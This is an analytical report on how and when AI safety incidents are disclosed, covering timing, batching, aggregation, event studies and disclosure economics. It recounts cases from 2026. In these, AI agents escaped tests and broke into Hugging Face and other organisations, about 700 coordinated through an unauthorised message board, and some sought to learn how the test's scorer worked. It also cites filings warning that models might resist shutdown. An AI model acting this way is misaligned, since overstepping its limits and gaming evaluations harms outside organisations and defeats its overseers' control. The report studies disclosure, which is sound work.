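# When and how AI safety incidents are disclosed: the effect of delay, batching and joint reports on what markets and regulators learn

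## What is disclosed, to whom, and which dates count

In AI incident disclosure, a company that builds or runs AI systems tells outsiders that a system has caused harm, escaped its limits, or become capable of something dangerous. Disclosure matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because much of what those models do happens in internal tests that outsiders cannot observe. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into the computers of outside organisations during tests. OpenAI disclosed this less than two weeks after the event, and Google about four months after. What outsiders learn, and when, depends on whether a developer reports at once or waits, reports events separately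 or together, and writes alone or with the other organisations involved.

### Safety incidents, near misses and capability changes

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside the limits its operator set, in a way that bears on safety. In May 2026, for example, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking ability, in one case by guessing passwords.

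A near miss is an event that could have become a safety incident but did not. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a model could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs led to break-ins. A run in which the model could have got out but stayed on its task is a near miss. Nobody could calculate the break-in rate, roughly one in 23,500 runs, without counting the near misses.

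A capability change is a gain in what a model can do that alters its risk, whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Cyber Risk is Going to Peak* (2026), a second-hand source from the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a clear case. Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times on the same benchmark. The risk from misuse had plainly risen, although nobody had been harmed.

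Whether an event is an incident or a near miss can depend on the definition. In September 2026 the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government that AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) had tried and apparently failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. Under the definition above, this is a safety incident if the agents' operator never asked for it, because an agent that attacks a government website has exceeded its limits whether or not it gets in. A definition that requires harm would exclude it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act count harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near harm. The paper found no widely adopted system for collecting near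 misses in AI.

### Who reads a report, and what for

The affected parties need a report most urgently. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens, the keys to their accounts, and to review recent activity. Users need very little information to do this and don't need to know who the intruder was, but the advice becomes less useful with every hour that a stolen token still works.

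Regulators have to decide whether to investigate and, later, whether the rules need changing. For this they need causes. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, drew up the questions that the Hugging Face case left open in July, among them how secure the test environment was, how long the breach went undetected, and whether similar events had come before it. (As their title implies, they doubt that existing law required a report at all.)

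Other developers use a report to decide whether to search their own records. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its records, and nine days later Anthropic published three incidents of its own. This is the best evidence in the episode for the value of an early report, since Anthropic might not otherwise have found those incidents.

Investors use disclosures to decide whether to hold or sell. On 21 July OpenAI said its models had escaped because of a flaw in another company's software, but it did not name the software. Shares in JFrog, a software company, fell 7.95% the next day. *JFrog Stock Fell 8% in a Day* (Asuncion, 2026), an article on an investment site, attributed the fall to OpenAI's statement. A single day's fall, not adjusted for the rest of the market, cannot establish that the statement was the cause. However, OpenAI named JFrog's product, Artifactory,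 on 28 July, so any trader who had sold on a guess that the software was JFrog's was correct.

Finally, the public decides which companies to trust and which rules to ask legislators for. It also includes specialists, and Arnold and Llerena credit much of the useful questioning in July to academics, staff at rival companies and online sceptics who had only the published facts to work from.

These groups want different things, so some reports never reach all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying event, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers and others. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends voluntary sharing for most near misses,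 arguing that broad reporting duties would bury the serious cases. Arnold and Llerena instead want reporting duties that apply before anyone is harmed. A wider duty would bind the Forum's own members, which is a reason to read its advice with some care, but its concern about volume is fair. Affected customers and investors don't learn about near misses that developers share only among themselves.

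### Seven dates, and one case

An incident has several dates. After it occurs, someone in an organisation notices it (detection) and someone establishes which system was responsible (attribution). Notice to those affected and to a regulator or other authority may come before or after publication. The full account usually comes last. A claim that a company "took ten days to report" depends on which two of these dates the speaker is comparing.

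The two parties in the Hugging Face case each had their own set of dates. The dates below come from Hugging Face's disclosure and from the statements and technical report that OpenAI published later.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 11–13 July | the same; its agents had reached the internet by 8 July |
| Detection | in the days before 16 July | 19 July |
| Attribution to OpenAI's models | 20 July | 20 July |
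| Notice to affected parties | 16 July, to users, in its public post | 20 July, to Hugging Face |
| Notice to an authority | by 16 July, to law enforcement | none mentioned in its statement of 21 July |
| Publication | 16 July | 21 July |
| Full account | by 28 July | 26 August |

Even the first row is open to argument. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' services. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, is dated 20 July, which is neither the date of the intrusion nor that of the disclosure. The monitor's entry on Anthropic's break-ins, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, although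 the events took place between April and July. The dates of such entries therefore can't be used to calculate reporting delays.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public, but it did not yet know which model had powered the agent, who was behind it, or whether customer data was affected. It wrote of an "attacker", and most people would have pictured a criminal. Four days later, the press could add little. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the breach as one of the first cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

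On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) corrected the earlier account on the point that mattered most to regulators and rival developers by disclosing that the agents were its own. They ran on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable model it described as "pre-release", and they had broken out of a test of hacking ability. OpenAI called these findings preliminary. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for the company to publish more.

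OpenAI disclosed more in stages. On 28 July it explained that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype never meant for release, which corrected a natural misreading of its first statement. On 5 August it gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference, which Willison (2026) used in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* to reconstruct how the company had discovered its own part in the incident. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because an intruder had used them. In its 21 July statement, OpenAI had said only that its security team discovered the activity "internally". This was accurate about the activity on its own network, but it left out that OpenAI had needed Hugging Face to connect that activity to the intrusion.

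The two long reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's ran to 37 pages and an outside analysis to 91 (Fortune, 2026). The outside analysis was written by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had written in July that the models broke in to obtain test solutions, but the outside team concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. A developer that had acted on the July version might have secured its test solutions without addressing the larger problem.

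Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on OpenAI's report to describe when the company detected problems. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken over an internal software service; they repaired it, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI went public within two days if the count starts on 19 July, but about eight weeks after the first sighting in May. The longer figure is somewhat unfair, since the May events were not the Hugging Face intrusion and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July alert did not know what the message board meant. The outside report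 cannot settle the matter. It was based on six days on site, concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the detection dates rest largely on OpenAI's word.

### Delay, batching, aggregation, pooling and joint reports

The simplest way for a discloser to change the flow of information is to release the same report later. An OpenAI agent got into a public Australian health statistics portal on 18 June 2026. Australians heard of it 98 days later, on 24 September, from their prime minister, who complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

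Batching means holding several reports back and releasing them together. Anthropic's post of 30 July has the form of a batch because it covers three separate incidents, the earliest from April (Willison, 2026). Anthropic found the April incident only in the review it began after 21 July, so the delay came from late detection rather than from withholding a known incident. Readers in May or June still knew no more about it than if Anthropic had withheld it.

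Aggregation replaces separate reports with a total or a summary, which hides individual events. For example, OpenAI's update of 28 July disclosed that, besides Hugging Face, the agents had used "four accounts on four services" and a few more in other tests, but it gave no names or dates for any of them. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services directly, but everyone else was left without these details. Four weeks later, the technical report supplied some of the missing information by dating the use of one account to 9–13 July.

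Pooling combines several developers' reports in one publication, often without names. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, though it assesses risk rather than only listing incidents. The companies could redact or anonymise the information they supplied, and could withdraw silently before approving any of it for publication. METR received more direct access to non-public information than in earlier arrangements. A pooled publication can still describe each event separately, but one that gives only a total also aggregates them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's count of misbehaviour by major developers' agents as 44 incidents, and readers cannot tell from that number alone how many each developer had.

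A joint report is one that two or more parties to an incident produce together. No report in this case fully fits that definition. Hugging Face's post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed, comes closest. The METR and Redwood analysis does not qualify because neither organisation was a party to the incident. The events of 20 July show the appeal of joint reporting, since each company held records the other lacked and comparing credentials settled who was responsible.

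These changes affect the reader differently, as a small example shows. Suppose that a developer has *n* incidents. Incident *i* has a date *t*ᵢ and a description *x*ᵢ, and its report could be ready on day *r*ᵢ. Separate reporting gives the reader each pair (*t*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ) on day *r*ᵢ. A batch gives the reader all *n* pairs on one later day *T*. From *T* onwards, a reader of the batch has the same information as a reader of the separate reports. The batch therefore only delays each report, by *T* − *r*ᵢ, and the delay is longest for the report that was ready first.

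Suppose three incidents occur on 10 April, 20 May and 5 July. Each report is ready five days after its incident, and all three are released together on 30 July. The finished reports therefore wait 106, 66 and 20 days. On 30 July, readers can still see that the incidents were six or seven weeks apart and whether they had the same cause.

The developer might publish only a total, such as "three incidents between April and July". That total could describe three break-ins in one week of April, followed by a repair that worked, or three in the last week of July, with no repair expected soon. The first case calls for little response, while the second might justify stopping the tests. Reading the total later doesn't help, because the individual incidents and their dates can't be recovered from it.

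Batching delays information without removing any only if the batch contains every report, dated and unrevised. A developer that drops an awkward report, or rewrites its April report to reflect what it knew in July, has removed content too. Delay alone can also make a report useless to some readers. For example, the owner of a stolen credential who hears about the theft 106 days late can no longer do anything useful with the information.

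Another weakness of totals is that they depend on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same organisation. The Hugging Face intrusion can be counted as one incident, as some 700 agents, or as the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction. With separate, dated reports, readers can recount by whatever rule suits their decision and apply the same rule to two developers who count differently.

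## Measuring how much a report tells its reader

A report is informative to the extent that it brings its reader's beliefs closer to the truth in time to change a decision. Anyone who sets or judges a disclosure timetable therefore has to estimate how much the report changes those beliefs and what the reader can still do when it arrives.

### What a report is worth

Suppose a company has given a developer's AI agent access to its systems. The company's prior probability that the agent has leaked its passwords is 5%. Under Bayes' rule, a warning from the developer multiplies the odds of a leak by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of receiving the warning if there was a leak divided by the chance of receiving it if there was none. If the developer sends a warning after 90% of leaks and, by mistake, in 1% of cases without one, the ratio is 90 and the company's estimate rises from 5%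 to about 83%. If the developer would have sent the same message whether or not there was a leak, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 5%.

The value of the new belief depends on the company's options. Suppose replacing the passwords costs $10,000 and a leak nobody deals with costs $100,000. Without a report, the company leaves the passwords alone, because a 5% chance of a leak means an expected loss of $5,000, which is less than the cost of replacing them. With a prompt and perfectly reliable report, the company would replace them only after a real leak, saving $90,000 in 5% of cases. Before anyone knows whether there has been a leak, such a report is therefore worth $4,500. Economists call this the value of information, which is the expected result of the best decision with the report minus that of the best decision without it.

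Delay reduces that value. If half the damage from a leak has happened by the time the report arrives, replacing the passwords saves $40,000, and the report is worth $2,000 in advance. If nine-tenths has happened, replacing them would prevent $10,000 of damage but also cost $10,000, so the report is worth nothing to this company, even though the damage is still going on.

A regulator that is revising its testing rules over the coming year loses very little if an incident report arrives a month late. No single deadline suits every reader, so a timetable has to start from the decisions readers face and when they will make them.

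A reader who knows how reliable a report is will, on average, be no worse off for having it, because they can ignore it. This may not hold if the reader mistakes a preliminary finding for a settled one, so developers have good reason to mark what they are unsure of, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

### Separate reports and summaries

The value of information depends on the decision, so two ways of reporting are hard to compare when they serve readers who face different decisions. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that source A is at least as useful as source B, for every reader and every decision, if and only if someone who had only A could produce B from it by summarising, deleting or adding random error.

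A reader can therefore never learn more from a summary computed from separate reports than from the reports themselves, if reading them takes no time or effort. Anyone who has the reports can compute the summary and act as its reader would, so they can do at least as well. They do better whenever a detail that the summary omits would change their decision.

Reading takes time, so a regulator with one analyst and several hundred reports may learn more from a good summary than from the reports themselves. This part of the Frontier Model Forum's worry about volume is sound. Publishing the summary together with the reports solves this problem.

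Blackwell's result also does not apply if whoever writes the summary adds their own knowledge, as METR's staff could when they drew on companies' non-public information. The same is true if the form of publication changes what developers write. Developers who expect each report to be published under their name may write guardedly, and a summary of frank reports can be more useful than a list of guarded ones. This is the most serious argument for pooling and aggregation, but it depends on how developers behave, which theory alone cannot establish.

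Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked. OpenAI's August report contained information that its July statement lacked, but it wasn't available in July, so which one served a reader better depends on when that reader had to act. A developer can avoid this choice by issuing an early notice and then a full account, because a reader who has both is at least as well off as a reader who has only one.

### What a reader can infer from silence

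Most of the time a developer reports nothing, and readers have to decide what to make of that. Let *p* be the probability that an incident has happened, and let *q* be the probability that the developer would have reported it by day *t* if it had. Assume for now that developers never report incidents that did not happen. A reader who has heard nothing by day *t* should then put the probability of an incident at

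*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

The numerator is the chance that an incident happened and went unreported. The denominator is the chance of hearing nothing for any reason.

Suppose the prior probability of an incident is 20%, so that 200 of 1,000 periods contain one. If the developer reports 90% of incidents by day *t*, readers hear of 180 and miss 20. They hear nothing in 820 periods, of which 20, or about 2.4%, contain an incident. If the developer reports only 30% by then, readers miss 140 incidents in 940 silent periods, or about 15%. Silence is therefore good evidence that nothing has happened when the developer reports promptly, but it only slightly lowers the reader's estimate when the developer reports slowly.

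| Share of incidents reported by day *t* | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Occasional false reports barely change these figures. If the developer wrongly reports an incident in 5% of the periods without one, the 2.4% rises to about 2.6%.

Detection matters much more, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. *q* can therefore never exceed the share of incidents the developer detects by day *t*. If that share is 60%, a reader who first put the chance of an incident at 20% cannot lower it below 9.1% after seeing no report, even if the developer reports every discovery within an hour. A shorter deadline does not help with incidents like Anthropic's break-in of April 2026, which the company did not find until July.

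Outsiders rarely know *q*, and events in the summer of 2026 showed why they should be cautious about it. According to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed break-ins by 5 August. Gemini's break-ins dated from May, but Google disclosed them only on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Someone who had heard nothing from Google by the end of August might have wrongly concluded that its tests had gone better. When companies disclose incidents in response to journalists' questions, *q* depends partly on what journalists happen to ask.

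The formula also treats all incidents alike. Suppose that small incidents have a prior probability of 15% and serious ones 5%, and that the developer reports 90% of the small ones by day *t* but only 30% of the serious ones, perhaps because they take longer to investigate. If it has reported nothing by then, the probability of a small incident is about 1.8% and that of a serious one about 4.1%. The total has fallen from 20% to about 6%, but an unreported incident is more than twice as likely to be serious as small. Readers can't work this out if the developer publishes only its average reporting time.

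### How an event study works

When a company has listed shares, researchers can use the share price to estimate how much a disclosure changed investors' beliefs. An event study measures how much the price moved around the disclosure beyond what the rest of the market explains. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes the usual method. The analyst uses data from an earlier period to estimate how the share normally moves with its industry and the wider market, then applies that relationship to their movements on the day of the event to calculate the expected return. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

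In *The Price of Permission* (2026), a finance paper, the relationship is

*r* = *α* + *βr*ₘ + *ε*,

where *r* is the share's return on a given day and *r*ₘ is the market's. The constant *α* is the share's average return on days when the market does not move, *β* is its sensitivity to the market, and *ε* is whatever the market does not explain. The paper estimates *α* and *β* over trading days 250 to 30 before the event. Stopping a month early keeps most of any leak out of the estimate. Adding up the abnormal returns over a chosen number of days, the event window, gives the cumulative abnormal return.

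The market's movement has to be subtracted first, as the second trading day of Anthropic's shares shows. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The next day its shares fell by about 12%, while the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than 4%, according to Mediafax's *Acțiunile Anthropic, dezvoltatorul Claude, au scăzut cu 12%*. Nobody could estimate Anthropic's *β* from one earlier day of trading. If it were 1, the abnormal return would be about −8%. At 2 it would be about −4%, and at 3 about zero.

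Analysts must also choose a model of expected returns and a window length. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025), which studies the filings of 189 Thai companies, tries three models: the share's own past average, the market relationship above, and a version with five explanatory factors. It uses windows of one, three and five days on either side of the event. A short window keeps out unrelated news but misses the reactions of slower investors. A longer window captures those reactions but adds noise. If a share's unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 2%, the standard deviation of the total is about 3.5% over three days and about 15% over sixty. A 10% fall would therefore stand out in a three-day window but be within the normal range of variation in a sixty-day one.

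Long windows matter because they can capture drift, in which the price keeps moving in the same direction for weeks after a disclosure. Drift suggests investors took time to notice the report or work out what it meant, so it is a rough sign of how hard the report was to use. But later news can produce the same pattern.

Averaging over many incidents reduces the noise if the incidents are reasonably independent. The AI disclosures of summer 2026 were not independent, because they came days apart and concerned similar failures. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024), a study of cyberattacks on companies, offers a partial remedy. For 126 attacks on 48 firms, it estimates the equations for all the firms together and allows the firms' unexplained movements to be correlated.

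### What share prices leave out

An event study needs the day investors learnt the news, and leaks make that day hard to identify. A study that dated the JFrog news to 28 July 2026, when OpenAI named the company's product, would have missed the fall in JFrog's shares six days earlier. A small abnormal return can therefore mean either that a report contained nothing new or that investors already knew the news.

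Other news on the same day causes the opposite problem. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to meet its safety goals, and its shares rose by 15.9%. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site, lists what else happened that day: reports of a coming Anthropic announcement on encryption, rumours of strong November revenue, and the shares' entry into the MSCI global indices at the close of trading, which obliges funds that track those indices to buy. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), from the same site, concludes that outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most. The rise is therefore not proof that investors reward caution. Prices from within the day would narrow down the cause a little, since the shares opened about 5% up and the rest of the rise came later.

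A disclosure can also move the benchmark. Johannesson and colleagues, economic consultants writing for the lawyers who hire such experts, give the example of the chipmaker Intel. When Intel announced a delay in 2020, shares in its rival AMD rose. That lifted an industry index containing AMD, which raised Intel's expected return and made its abnormal loss look too large.

AI incidents are more likely to lower rivals' share prices too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm its business. Suppose an incident cuts one developer's shares by 8% and, through its effect on rivals, an index of AI companies by 3%. With a *β* of 1, the study would subtract the index's fall and report a loss of 5% instead of the true 8%. Johannesson and colleagues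 suggest leaving affected rivals out of the index or using a market-only model.

The most serious limitation is that a share price reflects only what shareholders stand to gain or lose, so a price that barely moves is weak evidence that an incident was minor. When a stolen password costs its owner money, the developer's shareholders lose money only through lawsuits, lost customers or new rules. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic warned a catastrophe could cause damages too large to insure. Other people would bear most of a loss that large, and no event study of Anthropic's shares would count their part.

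There is still little research on how markets react to AI incidents. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%, but for only five American firms, none of them a frontier developer. In a sample this small, unrelated problems at one firm could account for much of the average. The study also reports a three-day loss of 0.13% for the financial industry as a whole.

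More work exists on capability changes. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) studies major model releases by comparing companies whose shares usually move with AI use to companies whose shares do not. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines early-2026 news, including an announcement by Anthropic, and describes its results as exploratory. Around one event in February, trading roughly doubled in the shares of both service vendors and the comparison group, so the rise can't be attributed to the vendors' exposure to AI.

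### Developers without listed shares

None of this applies directly to OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026, because OpenAI had no listed shares. Researchers can look instead at listed companies with a stake in the developer, but any effect on their share prices is hard to detect. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic at more than $100 billion each at the offer price. If an incident cut a $100 billion stake by a tenth, a company worth $2 trillion would lose $10 billion, or 0.5 per cent of its value. Shares in listed customers and rivals may react more strongly. Johannesson and colleagues recount that shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell in February 2026 after Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work.

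Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, measure this more directly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi used them to estimate that Anthropic lost about 4% of its value on news of its third-quarter revenue, weeks before it had a share price. The method works only if someone has already opened a market on a suitable question and enough people trade in it. Bond prices are another source, since a company can have traded debt without listed shares, but they mainly reflect the risk that the company fails to repay. An incident that slowed a developer's growth without threatening its solvency would hardly move them.

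Regulators and developers can measure how much a report tells its readers without using market prices. They can record what readers did after a report, such as how many customers changed their passwords and how soon, or whether a rival searched its own logs, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's statement. They can also ask a panel of informed readers for probabilities before and after a report, and score the answers once the facts are known. This directly measures how far beliefs moved towards the truth, and it works for harms that never affect shareholders. It requires planning, because someone has to collect the first answers before the report comes out.

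### Anthropic's move to the stock market

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before offering shares to the public. It made the filing public in October. The shares went on sale at $83 in November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record.

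An S-1 carries more legal weight than a blog post because investors can sue over material misstatements and omissions in it. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. US listed companies also have continuing duties, including reporting important events on Form 8-K between their periodic reports.

Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights the warnings that models might resist shutdown or gain access to other companies' systems. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly list many risks. A warning that a company would include whether or not the event had occurred has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so readers learn that the company has thought about the risk but almost nothing about whether the event has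 occurred.

Readers learn more from dated events, which they can check and compare with earlier accounts. For example, Anthropic's S-1 describes a hacking campaign of September 2025. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 targets in that campaign.

Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* quotes Anthropic as saying in the filing that its evidence on how fast AI is accelerating its own research comes largely from "lagging indicators". It adds that the company's ability to measure the gains of its newest models is limited. Even a developer that reported every capability gain as soon as it detected it would therefore report some of them late.

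Anthropic's shareholders are also limited in what they can do with a report. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a trust elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders can sell, but they can't outvote management, so a report is worth less to them than it would be at a company whose board they could replace. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. The share price reflects only the stockholders' interests.

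For now, Anthropic's share price is also a poor measure of how much a report tells investors. On 24 November the shares fell by about 13%, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. When the price can move that much without explanation, a drop of 3% or 4% after an incident report would be hard to attribute to the report. Agreements with the underwriters also stop most earlier holders from selling for up to 180 days, and the co-founders for up to 365, so some of the people who know most about the company's safety record cannot yet act on that knowledge by selling. Some of these restrictions end on 15 December, when up to 303 million more shares can come onto the market. The effect of an incident disclosed that week would be almost impossible to separate from the effect of the extra supply. A standard study uses 250 days of trading,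 which Anthropic will not have until about November 2027. Researchers can work with less, but their estimates of the share price's normal movements will be rough until then.

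## Why firms hold back bad news, and how it shows

In the formula for silence, the share of incidents that a developer reports by a given day was fixed. But a developer that can choose when to report partly controls that share, and can lower it for the news it least wants to disclose. Economists have studied this choice since about 1980, mostly in listed companies deciding what to tell investors.

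### Why silence does not always give a firm away

In the earliest theory, firms gain nothing by hiding bad news. Suppose a firm is worth between 0 and 100, every value is equally likely, and only its manager knows the true one. If all firms kept quiet, investors would pay the average, 50. Every manager whose firm was worth more than 50 would then prove it to get a better price. The remaining silent firms would be worth 25 on average, so those worth more than 25 would disclose too, and so on down to the worst firm. Economists call this unravelling. It ends with every firm disclosing, because investors come to read silence as the worst possible news.

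*Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2012) lists three conditions for full disclosure: disclosure must cost nothing, outsiders must be able to verify it, and everyone must know that the manager has the information. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) dropped the last condition. In their model, the manager knows the firm's value only with probability *p*, and a manager who doesn't know it cannot prove their ignorance.

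Silent firms are then a mixture. Some managers know nothing, and their firms are worth 50 on average. Others know that their firm is worth less than *c*, the price investors pay for a silent firm, and keep quiet because speaking would lower the price. Investors pay the average value of the mixture:

*c* = [50(1 − *p*) + (*c*/2)(*pc*/100)] / [(1 − *p*) + *pc*/100].

The solution is *c* = 100*s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*. If *p* is 75%, *c* is about 33, so a third of the managers who know their firm's value hide it, and half of all silent firms are hiding something. If *p* rises to 99%, *c* falls to about 9, and one in eleven managers who know the value hides it.

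In AI safety, *p* corresponds to the chance that a developer has checked its records and knows what its models did. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had broken into discovered the break-ins until the last week of July 2026. Outsiders can't tell a developer that doesn't know about an incident from one that knows and stays silent, which makes it easier to stay silent. A rule that made every developer search its test records by a set date would therefore make silence harder to maintain, even if the rule didn't require publication.

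### Waiting for other news

Dye's manager decides only once whether to disclose, but *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models a manager who can wait. This manager learns one fact at a random time, and investors meanwhile receive public news that bears on the firm's value, such as industry-wide figures.

Suppose a manager can prove that the firm is worth 40, while investors currently pay 38 for it. In a month, industry figures will either raise that price to 55 or cut it to 25, with equal probability. Disclosure today fixes the price at 40. If the manager waits, the price stays at 38 for a month. If the figures are then good, the manager says nothing and the price rises to 55. If they are bad, the manager discloses and the price is 40. Waiting therefore keeps the price 2 lower for a month, in return for an even chance that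 it ends up 15 higher, so the manager waits. Other managers in the industry are in a similar position, so disclosures cluster after bad figures.

This matches company data, where earnings warnings cluster within industries and firms issue them sooner when conditions worsen, but good news does not cluster in the same way. A model with only one date cannot produce the effect, because firms in it have no later date to wait for.

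The AI disclosures of summer 2026 look like such a run. OpenAI published on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, and Meta by 5 August. Once OpenAI's statement had made readers suspicious of every developer, a developer with a fairly mild incident had less to lose by reporting it. But Anthropic found its incidents only in a search that OpenAI's statement prompted, so it had not been holding them back. Readers need to know when each developer first learned of its incidents to tell whether a cluster of disclosures came from waiting or from searching.

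Firms often have more than one thing to report, which changes how investors interpret the timing of a disclosure. A model that Guttman and colleagues published in 2014 has two periods and two facts. In each period, the manager may learn any fact still unknown and may disclose any fact already learned. Investors never see when the manager learned a fact. If two firms have each disclosed only the same one fact by the end, one in the first period and the other in the second, the later discloser's share price is at least as high as the earlier one's, and sometimes higher. Most people would expect investors to reward the earlier discloser, because it seems less likely to be hiding something.

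The explanation lies in the second fact, which neither firm has disclosed. Suppose that, after an early disclosure, investors estimate this fact at 45 on a scale of 100. Any manager who knew it was above 45 would have disclosed it to raise the price, so every manager who is hiding it has a figure below 45. After a late disclosure, investors also consider that the manager may have known the second fact from the start and learned the first only recently. Such a manager would have disclosed the second fact in the first period if it had been above the threshold at that time, say 35. Investors can therefore rule out managers who knew the second fact from the start and are hiding a figure between 35 and 45. Because those figures are all below the average of 45, ruling them out raises the investors' estimate, and the price rises with it.

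This result holds only in certain equilibria, and it ignores any harm the delay itself causes, which may be most of the harm when a password is stolen. It also depends on investors not knowing when the manager learned the fact. If an incident report states when the developer first knew, readers can no longer assume that a late reporter had only just found out.

### Withheld bad news in company data

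Researchers testing these theories cannot see what managers withhold, so Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for its effect on share prices. If managers let good news leak out as it arrives but hold bad news until it passes some threshold, prices should rise only a little on a good announcement, because part of the news is already in the price, and fall further on a bad one, which releases everything the managers have held back. They found this asymmetry and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper from a university course, describes the announcements as dividend changes and managers' own forecasts. The evidence is indirect, because if the typical dividend cut is larger than the typical increase, prices would fall further even if no manager had waited.

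In *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, Bao, Kim and colleagues treated unusually heavy short selling as a sign that a firm had unpublished bad news, because short sellers profit when a share falls. Firms with more of this apparent bad news disclosed less, as measured by their earnings guidance and 8-K filings. The tendency was weaker where firms faced a higher risk of lawsuits and stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price, as one would expect if managers were withholding news on purpose. However, short sellers can be wrong, and the method assumes that they and the managers know roughly the same things.

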